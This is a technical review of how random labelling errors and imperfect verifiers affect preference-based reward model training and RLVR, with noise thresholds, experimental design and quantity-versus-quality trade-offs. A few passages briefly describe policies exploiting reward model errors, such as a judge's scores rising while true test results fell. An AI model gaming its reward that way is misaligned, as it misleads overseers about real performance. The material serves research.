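The exchange rate between noisy and clean labels should be measured at more than one target score, because it may depend on the target. In this table, reaching a score of 59 takes 2,000 labels with 20% errors or about 720 clean ones, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio is nearly constant across targets, so errors act like the loss of a fixed share of the labels. In a real sweep, the ratio could rise with the target. If scores at some error rate level off below the target, no number of labels with that error rate is enough to reach it, so no exchange rate exists.

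The wider the gaps between label budgets in a sweep, the less precisely it can locate a break-even point. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 labels and used it to label other pairs. It then compared the resulting dataset with sets of 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 original labels by training models on each. The break-even point fell between 1,000 and 2,500, so the method made the 500 labels as useful as somewhere between two and five times as many original labels.

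### Choices that create or hide an effect

A comparison of error types is fair only if the error rates are equal. A simulated labeller's settings alone do not always determine its error rate, since the same β can produce different rates on different tasks. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tuned three kinds of noise to the same measured error rate.

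The teacher that Li and colleagues based on joint forces shows why measurement is necessary. If the forces in the two clips differ by D, its formula flips the label with probability (1 + D)/(2 + D) when the first clip has the larger forces and 1/(2 + D) when the second does. These probabilities average 50% for every D, so the formula flips half the labels if the clips come in random order. The 10% to 40% error rates in their comparison therefore require some further step, such as applying the formula to only some pairs.

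If the datasets for budgets of 500 and 1,000 comparisons contain different pairs, a model trained on the larger one may do better because its pairs are more informative. Aouad and colleagues avoided this by nesting the datasets, so that each larger dataset contained all the smaller ones. Using a new random order for each seed keeps the whole curve from depending on one lucky order.

Results also depend on whether the simulated labeller judges each pair once or gives a new answer every time the pair comes up in training. If the error rate is 20% and training passes over the data ten times, new answers give a typical pair about eight correct labels and two wrong ones, and the errors largely cancel. If the labels are stored instead, a fifth of the pairs have the wrong label in all ten passes. Real preference datasets store their labels, so simulating new answers makes noise look less harmful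 than it would be in practice. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time and warn that their controlled experiments do not represent a checker with persistent blind spots.

Researchers also have to decide whether to retune hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before training, at each error rate. Retuning shows what a team could achieve by adapting to noisy labels, while keeping the settings fixed shows what happens if the team doesn't notice the noise. Both are useful, but fixed settings that suit clean labels can exaggerate the harm from noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept one main configuration and separately tested whether stronger regularisation would help.

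Retuning hyperparameters for each condition is fair only if every condition gets the same number of tuning attempts. Using the true reward to pick the best settings also gives the simulated team information that no real team has. Patterson and colleagues recommend running each setting several times during selection, then running the chosen settings again for the final comparison, because otherwise a setting may win through one lucky run.

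In B-Pref, the agent collects labels during training, and the teacher compares clips of the agent's recent behaviour. This is realistic for robotics, but a wrong label early on changes what the agent does next and therefore which clips the teacher sees. A poor final score may reflect wrong labels, less useful clips or both. A fixed dataset separates these causes but leaves out a feedback loop that many real systems have.

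Reporting a policy's best score instead of its last can reverse a result. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with an uncorrupted reward, its score on held-out problems peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. With 10% errors, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542, so the errors seemed slightly harmful at the peak but helpful by the end. Neither difference means much, because there were only two clean runs and one noisy run. For their main results, they averaged two late checkpoints, which were the same for every run.

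*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a published ranking that depended on whether maximum or final scores were used. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, on a set of Atari games, but CURL's developers had reported its maximum scores and compared them with DER's final scores. When both were scored the same way, DER came out ahead. The maximum is a reasonable measure of how much reward a perfectly timed stop could achieve, but finding it requires the true reward.

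Finally, a sweep needs a baseline whose labels carry no information, usually because half of them are wrong at random. Any improvement over the starting policy in this baseline must come from something other than the labels. In the experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, such labels left the policy slightly worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues flipped half the test results, but their reward still carried some information because the policy lost 0.25 points whenever it failed to put its code in the required format. It could therefore improve by learning the format alone.

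### Measuring performance

Robotics experiments often report the normalised return, which B-Pref used for its walking tasks. It is the average return of the policy trained on labels divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward, so averages of 720 and 900 give 0.8. This ratio can overstate how well a method does on tasks where any policy scores well. If a policy trained on random labels averages 450, the method gains only 270 of the 450 points between that level and 900, or 60%.

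Text experiments more often use the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's output has a higher true reward than the starting policy's. A win rate of 50% means neither policy wins more often. The win rate ignores how much better or worse each output is, so a policy that slightly improves 80% of its answers and makes the rest much worse still has a win rate of 80%.

To include optimisation pressure in the sweep, researchers need to measure the true reward at fixed values of K. Using the same KL penalty λ in every run does not keep K fixed. Random errors like the mistake teacher's flatten the reward model's scores, so the same penalty stops the policy closer to its starting point. Researchers might then blame wrong labels for a loss that partly comes from weaker optimisation, or credit noisy labels with preventing overoptimisation. Best-of-n avoids this problem because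 it uses only the order of the scores.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable, even at equal K. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needs far more K to reach the same proxy reward, and they advise against using K to compare methods. Because reward model scores have no natural zero point, they also shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which makes gains comparable between reward models.

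### Choosing an evaluator

The evaluator should use the true reward, without the errors that the experimenter added to the labels. If it shares a bias with the labels, a policy that exploits that bias appears to improve, as happens when a gold reward model favours long answers.

Random errors in the evaluator are less dangerous if they are independent of the labeller's. If a policy's real win rate is 80% and the evaluator gets a random 20% of comparisons wrong, the measured win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. These errors shrink the measured differences between policies, but on average the policies' ranking stays the same. Errors the evaluator shares with the labeller can reverse the ranking.

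Plesner and colleagues scored every policy by running its code on the uncorrupted tests, including policies trained on a language model's predictions of whether the tests would pass. When a small model was the judge, the scores it gave kept rising while the policy's results on the uncorrupted tests declined, so the judge's scores alone would not have revealed the decline. The two sets of scores cover different problems, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the judge's error.

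For open-ended text, there is often no such test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots GPT-4-judged win rates against K, using GPT-4 as a stand-in for the gold reward. A separate judge is better than reusing the labeller, but it may have similar preferences, particularly if the labeller is a related language model.

### Seeds and uncertainty

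The most common weakness in these sweeps is too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see how far off a typical study's results could be. Most studies of this benchmark had used three or five runs, but estimating the median score precisely took closer to 50 to 100.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. B-Pref also used it. For eight runs scoring 12, 55, 60, 62, 66, 68, 71 and 95, it is the average of 60, 62, 66 and 68, or 64. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median does to give a stable estimate.

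In a sweep over label quality, failed runs may be part of the effect being measured. If noisy labels make one policy in five collapse, the interquartile mean can hide the collapses completely, because it drops the lowest quarter of runs. Patterson and colleagues urge caution about dropping outliers for a similar reason: researchers seldom have grounds for treating a bad run as unrepresentative. Plotting every run alongside the interquartile mean makes the failures visible and requires no extra training runs.

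A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for either kind of average. The researcher resamples the runs with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked well with ten runs per game, but that the intervals were too narrow with three. Their calculations pooled 26 games, so five runs at a single combination of error rate and budget provide much weaker evidence.

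The full grid partly makes up for this. Each error rate in the worked design appears with five budgets and five seeds, so its average effect rests on 25 reward models. Interactions still depend on the individual combinations, and the 25 combinations form 300 pairs. If no real differences existed, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 15 false positives. Researchers can choose a few comparisons in advance or correct for the number of tests, as Aouad and colleagues do.

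Intervals matter most when the claim is that noise does no harm. In the main experiment by Plesner and colleagues, average scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%. But the 95% interval for the difference at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they acknowledge that larger losses are possible. That interval reflects variation between seeds on one set of 90 problems. Each problem is worth 1.1 points, so a different set could shift the result by more than that one-point margin.

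## How much do random labelling errors reduce performance?

Random errors usually reduce performance only slightly when they affect a small share of the labels, and much more as the error rate approaches 50%. The error rate at which performance starts to fall steeply varies between experiments, partly because they add the errors in different ways.

### How flipped labels weaken a preference

Suppose labellers would prefer output A to output B with probability p if they made no random mistakes. If each label then flips with probability ε, the recorded winner is A with probability

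p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, a 90% preference for the better output falls to 82% at ε = 0.1 and 58% at ε = 0.4. The better output still gets most of the labels at any error rate below 50%, so a learner with unlimited labels could rank the two outputs correctly. But the margin above 50% shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size.

Flips also limit how far apart the reward model places two outputs. Training turns a preference of p′ into a score gap of log[p′/(1 − p′)]. Even if A is so much better that p = 1, p′ is only 1 − ε, so the fitted gap for that pair on its own cannot exceed log[(1 − ε)/ε]. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.2, which is the gap that the mistake teacher's labels imply. The limit affects large differences most. With 10% errors, a true gap of 3 becomes 1.8 and a true gap of 5 becomes 2.1, so the labels barely distinguish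 a bad answer from a much worse one.

A simple calculation shows why random labelling errors reduce performance mostly at high error rates. Reward models are rarely trained on the same pair of responses twice, but the labels for many pairs depend on the same question, such as whether an accurate summary is better than an inaccurate one. Suppose 25 labels bear on one such question and the model learns the majority answer.

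| Error rate | Share of the lead that remains | Largest fitted gap for one pair | Chance that most of 25 labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.85 | 98% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.41 | 85% |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

With 25 labels per item, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% barely changes how often the majority label is right, but raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the majority's accuracy by 35 percentage points. With fewer labels, accuracy starts to fall at lower error rates. The majority of three labels is right 97% of the time at a 10% error rate and 78% of the time at 30%.

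### Mislabelling in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz et al. (2018) trained an agent on nine games using recordings of an expert player and 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. A script compared the clips by game score, and the researchers varied how often it gave the wrong answer. Contractors hired to compare clips made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated error rates in this range had little effect on performance in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

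Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of clips contain no reward and the script labels them ties. Only a few labels concern the events that score points, so wrong labels are less likely to be outvoted by correct ones. If three labels concern an event and 10% of labels are wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. An agent that had to learn ten such events would get at least one of them backwards about a quarter of the time.

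Points are also rare in Private Eye, but the agent did worse when it learned from comparisons than when it only imitated the expert, even with correct labels. There was therefore little performance for labelling errors to reduce.

These results may understate the harm to an ordinary reward model, because Ibarz and colleagues used a training method that already allowed for errors at about the rate the contractors made them. They assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, so they replaced the predicted preference P with 0.9P + 0.05, which is the flip formula with ε = 0.05.

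Random mistakes also explain only part of why agents trained by contractors did worse in some games than agents trained by the script. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the contractors penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Some of the 5% to 10% may therefore reflect the contractors' different view of the goal rather than random mistakes.

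### Language models trained on preferences

In 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler ran a larger sweep on language models. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters, small even for 2024, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply as a chatbot. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters provided the true reward. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired them at random. The gold model chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers added errors to these choices at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the policy with DPO, repeating each setting five to ten times. They used the gold model to measure the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy.

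They introduced errors in three ways: flipping labels uniformly, like B-Pref's mistake teacher; choosing between responses using the Bradley–Terry formula, like its stochastic teacher; and adding normally distributed noise to each response's gold reward before comparing them. Judging by the settings they needed to match the error rates, a Bradley–Terry labeller with β = 1 would have mislabelled about 21% of summary comparisons and 29% of chatbot comparisons.

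On these tasks, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The 30-point loss reported in the abstract applies only to this higher range. Even at a 45% error rate, the trained policy beat the policy it started from more than half the time.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between the three types at equal error rates. This is surprising, because the stochastic teacher makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, where they matter least. One possible reason is that both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so few pairs differed very widely in quality. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win or loss.

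The type of error did matter for the remedies they tried. Their filter kept only pairs for which the gold rewards implied a preference with confidence above a set threshold. At a threshold of 80%, it removed every pair with a reward gap below about 1.4, more than half the data. Performance still improved consistently for the Bradley–Terry and normal-noise errors, because these fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards. The filter did not help with uniform flips, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as the ones it removed. At a threshold of 99%, so little data remained that performance fell for every type of error.

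A real team could not copy this filter exactly, because it used the true reward to measure confidence, and a team that had the true reward could correct the labels instead. The result shows that removing close pairs can be worthwhile, but not how well a team could identify them from noisy labels alone.

Stronger regularisation did not protect the policy from random labelling errors. Increasing the KL penalty generally made no difference and sometimes worsened performance, while increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly reduced the win rate. This is probably because uniform errors already reduce how far training moves the policy from its starting point, and both methods reduce it further.

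### Automatic checkers and two error rates

Many experiments since 2025 use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the labeller with an automatic checker that marks each answer as right or wrong. The checker may compare a maths solution with a reference answer or run tests on code. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), and the two rates often differ. A strict program may reject a correct fraction because the reference answer is a decimal, while a language model acting as a judge may accept a wrong answer that sounds careful.

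Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the average reward for an answer as

average reward = (1 − FP − FN) · R + FP

Here R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates. If both equal ε, the formula is the same as for flipped preferences. The main simulation used an FP of 10% and an FN of 20%, so the average reward for correct answers was 0.7 higher than for wrong ones, instead of 1 higher. On maths problems, models trained on these rewards did worse than models trained with a correction for the errors. The models trained with the correction did almost as well as models trained on error-free rewards.

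### The threshold in "Rate or Fate?"

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that whether training succeeds depends on the sign of a single number:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. If the checker has the same error rate ε on correct and wrong answers, J is 1 − 2ε, so it reaches zero when half the verdicts are wrong.

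Their argument concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, so after this rescaling the two differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the checker's marks. If w is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, w changes at the rate

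dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

When J is positive, w keeps falling towards zero, so in this theory errors slow training but do not change where it ends. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and when J is negative, the model ends up giving wrong answers.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. Their equation implies that the slowdown can be much larger, because errors also change σ. Suppose the checker rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.5. Compared with a perfect checker, progress is exactly half as fast on a problem that the policy gets wrong half the time, about a third as fast on one it gets wrong 90% of the time, and about a ninth as fast at 99%. Progress is also about a ninth as fast once the policy gets a problem wrong only 1% of the time. A team with a fixed training budget could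 therefore finish with a worse policy, even if unlimited training would close the gap.

The policy must also get the answer right occasionally, because the algorithm can only make answers more likely after it has sampled them. The equation describes an average over very large groups and small training steps, but real groups are small. If the policy gets a problem wrong 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one, while a checker with 25% errors rewards about four wrong answers per group.

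Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python code using feedback with simulated errors. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. These results support the prediction about direction, but each run made only two passes through the data, too few to show that training with noisy feedback eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with clean feedback.

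Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. When errors also depend on the answer's format, a positive J does not guarantee improvement. Cai and colleagues kept false positives at 20% and set false negatives to 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in others, so J was 0.75 for the standard formats and 0.35 for the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's average score still fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 afterwards. Versions trained with corrections for the errors reached 31.2 and 31.9, so the model could learn from the problems.

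### What "An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough" measured

Plesner and colleagues also found small losses at moderate error rates and a steep fall at higher ones. They trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs, each checked by three tests. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus the penalty for missing code blocks. Before training, the model scored 0.487. Each row of the table averages two late checkpoints across three to six runs.

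| Error rate | Score after training | Change from clean training | Share of the clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | 100% |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | 99% |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 points | 99% |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 points | 95% |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 points | 79% |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 points | Below the starting score |

The results at 50% varied enormously between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

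These errors were milder than most labelling mistakes. Each time a problem came up, the researchers either kept the test results of all 16 sampled answers or reversed them all. They also tried reversing each answer's results independently, at an error rate of 10%. With these independent errors, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group errors and 0.884 for clean training. GLM4 9B, another language model, finished at 0.835 instead of 0.895. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but both models scored lower with independent errors.

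GRPO's rescaling probably explains part of this difference. Suppose all 16 answers are correct. Reversing the whole group gives them all the same wrong mark, so none is above average and the policy does not change. If each mark instead had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 81% of such groups would contain at least one wrong mark, and GRPO would push the policy away from the correct answers marked wrong. This happens more often as training goes on, because the policy solves more of the problems.

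Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, with five levels of each from 5% to 50%. The best score in each run fell from 0.892 when both rates were 5% to 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, the marks contain no information about correctness, so the model can learn only from the format penalty. The 11-point drop may understate the harm from such marks, because 0.781 is a peak score averaged over two runs that used the same seed. In the main sweep, the average peak at 50% was 0.599.

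The grid cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each problem, the researchers made one random draw for false negatives and another for false positives, and applied both results to the whole group of answers. If only one draw caused an error, every answer got the same mark, so the policy learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both did, every mark was reversed. When both error rates were 50%, a quarter of groups kept the right marks, a quarter had them reversed, and half had the same mark for every answer. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probabilities of these three outcomes.

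Because of this symmetry, swapping the two error rates should leave the score about the same, so the differences between swapped pairs give a rough measure of how much scores vary by chance. Some pairs differ by more than 0.02. For example, the peak was 0.860 with 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. Differences of this size elsewhere in the grid are therefore weak evidence of a real effect. The broad pattern is clearer, since every combination with J of at least 0.3 peaked at 0.860 or higher, while the two with J = 0.1 peaked at 0.823 and 0.843.

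### Why studies disagree about the harm

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) contradicts the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper. Plesner and colleagues describe Zhu and Kang's paper as a rebuttal of a 2025 finding that Qwen models can learn maths from incorrect rewards. Differences between the experiments can explain much of this kind of disagreement.

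Task difficulty affects how many useful labels there are to offset the wrong ones. An error rate that did little harm in most Atari games was damaging in Montezuma's Revenge. In B-Pref's robot tasks, which had small label budgets, a 10% error rate often reduced performance. In RLVR, errors slow learning most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

Errors that are redrawn each time the model sees a problem also do less harm than errors that stay fixed. Plesner and colleagues' model had seen each of its 374 training problems about 33 times by the end of the main comparison, so the redrawn errors had many chances to cancel out. If 20% of the problems had instead had fixed errors, failing code would have been rewarded every time on about 75 problems. Wrong labels in a stored preference dataset are also fixed, but correct labels on similar pairs can still outweigh them.

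How much labelling errors reduce performance depends on the starting model's ability. Qwen3 8B already passed many of the tests before training, so it probably produced some correct answers to reinforce on most problems. Its early answers also often hit the length limit before the code was finished. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish, which the uncorrupted format penalty encouraged at every error rate. A model that already finished its answers but rarely got them right would depend much more on accurate labels.

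The choice of measure can make a loss hard to detect. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on graduate-level science questions, where clean training raised its best score from 0.540 to 0.600. With 30% errors, its best score was 0.603. Because clean training added only six points and each setting had one run, a moderate loss could easily go undetected in this experiment.

Labelling errors made the model less reliable on the Python problems but did not reduce the share it could solve with repeated attempts. The model trained on clean labels wrote a program that passed all three tests on 81% of single attempts, compared with 76% for the model trained with a 40% error rate. With 16 attempts per problem, both models solved 89% of the problems.

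## When can more labels make up for worse labels?

More labels can make up for random errors at any error rate below 50%. The number needed rises steeply as the rate approaches 50%, and we can predict it only if the errors are independent. When labellers repeat the same mistakes, extra labels eventually stop helping, and the money is better spent on a few good labels.

### The exchange rate for independent errors

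Suppose a learner uses many labels to settle one question, such as whether accuracy matters more than coverage in a summary, and adopts the majority answer. The right answer's lead is the share of labels that support it minus the share that support the wrong answer. If error-free labels would split 60–40 in favor of the right answer, its lead is 0.2. Randomly flipping labels at rate ε shrinks a lead of v to (1 − 2ε)v on average.

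The majority of k labels is wrong only if their average falls short of its expected value by at least the whole lead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool in Diochnos's *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), limits the chance of that:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ 2 · exp(−k · (1 − 2ε)² · v² / 2)

If errors halve the lead, the learner needs four times as many labels to reach the same certainty. In general, the number of labels needed for a given certainty grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the probability that a label is wrong.

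| Error rate | Labels needed to replace one error-free label | Labels for 95% certainty if error-free labels split 60–40 | Highest price worth paying, as a share of an error-free label's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 65 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 103 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 185 | 36% |
| 25% | 4 | 268 | 25% |
| 40% | 25 | 1,690 | 4% |

The third column uses a normal approximation, which is more exact than Hoeffding's inequality, and gives nearly the same ratios.

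The same rate applies when a learner chooses between models. A reward model that misranks a share e of pairs disagrees with noisy labels on a share ε + (1 − 2ε)e. At ε = 25%, models that misrank 20% and 30% of pairs disagree with the labels 35% and 40% of the time. The better model still disagrees less often, as Diochnos explains for random flips in general, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many labels.

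Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a similar result for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. With n comparisons and d policy parameters, the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

To keep this limit fixed, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof assumes that the learner knows ε, that the policy is log-linear, and that the starting model's outputs cover the relevant features well.

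No learning method can avoid this growth in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that classification with random label errors requires a number of examples at least proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The theorem is about quantum learners, but it also applies to ordinary ones, because a quantum learner can measure its examples and use them as ordinary data.

### Where the calculation breaks down

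The exchange rate applies to hard questions, where even error-free labels disagree. If error-free labels always agreed, one would be enough to determine the answer, but it would take about 65 labels with a 40% error rate to reach 95% certainty, far more than the 25 in the table.

The errors must also be independent, and the learner must give every label equal weight. Suppose half the labellers are perfect and half guess. The overall error rate is 25%, so the team needs four times as many labels as it would if every labeller were perfect. If it can identify the guessers and ignore them, it needs only twice as many.

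When all labels are weighted equally, adding poor labels to good ones can also do harm. Certainty depends on the average lead multiplied by the square root of the number of labels. A small batch of new labels raises that product only if its average lead is more than half that of the existing labels. If the existing labels have 10% errors, a small batch helps only if its error rate is below 30%. Labels with 40% errors help only once they outnumber the existing ones by more than eight to one.

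In OpenAI's summarisation project, the poorer labels were apparently worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels given with low confidence made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with researchers did not help either.

### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

A team with money for extra labels can have several people judge each pair or have one person judge each of many pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting among labellers as standard practice in training reward models. If three labellers are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

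p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three labels are each correct 72% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label is correct 81% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels on pairs that several people had judged, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to only 77%.

The 81% prediction assumes the researchers are always right. If they were, and the labellers' errors were independent, two labellers would agree with each other only 60% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time, so at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

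Labellers may have made some of the same errors. If all three overlook the same invented detail in a summary, voting cannot correct them. The researchers' answers, used as the reference, were probably also noisy. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so each would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent. Labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, so a labeller would then be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. That majority would agree with the researchers only about 78% of the time, because the researchers would sometimes be wrong.

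This is so close to the observed 77% that a noisy reference could explain nearly the whole shortfall. Voting may therefore have cut the labellers' error rate from 18% to 8%, a much larger improvement than the five-point rise suggests. But shared errors could still have contributed, because the 73% figure has a margin of four points and comes from a different set of comparisons.

Even when voting reduces errors, it may be better to spend the money on labeling new pairs. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, three labels with 28% errors are together worth 0.58 of an error-free label if they are on three different pairs. If they are on the same pair and combined by majority vote, the resulting label has 19% errors and is worth 0.38. Labeling new pairs is better at every error rate below 50%, provided that pairs cost almost nothing to produce and are equally informative. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected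 one label per pair for a similar reason, to get through as many comparisons as possible.

Experiments on classification suggest that labelling the same example more than once becomes worthwhile when labels are poor enough. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once beats labelling a few several times if the workers' quality is above a threshold. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) compared these two uses of a fixed labelling budget, using datasets of poker hands and handwritten digits. As noise increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable relative to labelling new ones. In *ActiveLab* (2023), which used simulated labellers on a robot-navigation dataset, relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

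The (1 − 2ε)² rule doesn't predict this reversal. One reason may be that real classifiers don't average out errors as efficiently as a simple vote does. ActiveLab also chose which examples to relabel, so it could focus on those with suspicious labels, and it had only 1,500 unlabelled examples. A language model can generate almost unlimited new pairs, so these results may not apply to preference data.

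*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes asking the same person twice instead of hiring several annotators, and supports this with a model in which errors are rare and independent. Asking again may catch a careless mistake, but someone who has misunderstood the instructions will probably give the same wrong answer.

### Cheap labels and good labels under one budget

Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, weak labels and expensive, correct ones. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correct answers to a yes-or-no version of a language task, then used it to label new examples. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on these weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. Prices were in a fictional currency in which $1 buys one correct label, and each weak label cost $0.10.

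Three regimes emerged:

- Up to $64, the best strategy was to buy only weak labels. The budget bought too few correct labels to train the model properly.
- Between $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. The team could buy enough weak labels for the model to learn most of what they had to teach, and then improve it with correct ones.
- From about $1,024, correct labels alone worked best.

The table gives the highest accuracy on three of the tasks, with standard deviations over three seeds. Random guessing would score 50%. The prompted version also puts two weakly labelled examples before each question. The best share of weak labels applies to both versions at the $0.10 price.

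| Budget | Accuracy, weak labels at $0.10 | Same, with two examples in the prompt | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy without the prompt, weak labels at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% (± 3) | 63% (± 7) | 100% | 50% (± 2) |
| $65 | 70% (± 2) | 75% (± 2) | 100% | 56% (± 4) |
| $257 | 77% (± 2) | 77% (± 3) | 90% | 63% (± 4) |
| $1,025 | 82% (± 2) | 84% (± 1) | 30% | 80% (± 2) |
| $4,097 | 87% (± 1) | 88% (± 1) | 0% | 87% (± 1) |

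The mixture at $1,025 doesn't quite fit the stated threshold, probably because Mallen and Belrose based their thresholds on an average over five tasks. The shares are percentages of labels, not of money spent. At $257, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so slightly more than half the money goes to correct labels.

The price of weak labels mattered most at moderate budgets. Raising it from $0.10 to $0.50 lowered accuracy by 14 points at a budget of $257 but did not lower it at the largest budget, $4,097. At that budget, a variant of the method that rewards confident predictions did best with no weak labels, even when they cost $0.01 each.

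Mallen and Belrose found that the value of weak labels fell as the budget grew, so a constant exchange rate between weak and correct labels cannot produce these regimes. At a constant rate, weak labels with independent errors and a tenth of the price would be the better buy at every budget as long as fewer than 34% of them were wrong. Mallen and Belrose attribute the decline to the model approaching convergence on the weak labels, after which another dollar's worth of them adds less than a single correct label. The small model's errors probably also recur on similar examples, and more labels from the same source do not remove those errors.

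Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, and using only correct labels was always best for it. The weak labels in this experiment were 70.2% accurate. If their errors had been independent, ten weak labels would have been worth 1.6 correct labels for the same price.

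Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for the effect of model size weak, because OpenAI's service differs from their own training method and GPT-4o-mini had already received further training that may have made the questions easier. The trend is plausible for tasks that a model has largely mastered in pretraining, since it may need only a few labels to learn what the question is. But a model cannot know in advance how a particular group of people wants to trade accuracy against coverage, so it may still need preference labels.

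The study also covers only classification, not reinforcement learning. A classifier that is right 87% of the time may be useful on its own, but a policy trained with it as the reward model may learn to exploit the 13% of cases it gets wrong.

### When more preference data adds nothing

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), more preference data did not make up for lower quality. In an early version of the project, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model. Adding pairs that people and language models had checked improved it steadily. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to get a higher average score on six benchmarks than the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.

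Random errors could explain some of this, since a learner that weights all labels equally gains little from adding poor ones. But reversing the labels that failed both the human and language-model checks consistently improved the reward model. This suggests those labels were probably wrong more often than right. If so, collecting more of them would have made the model worse.

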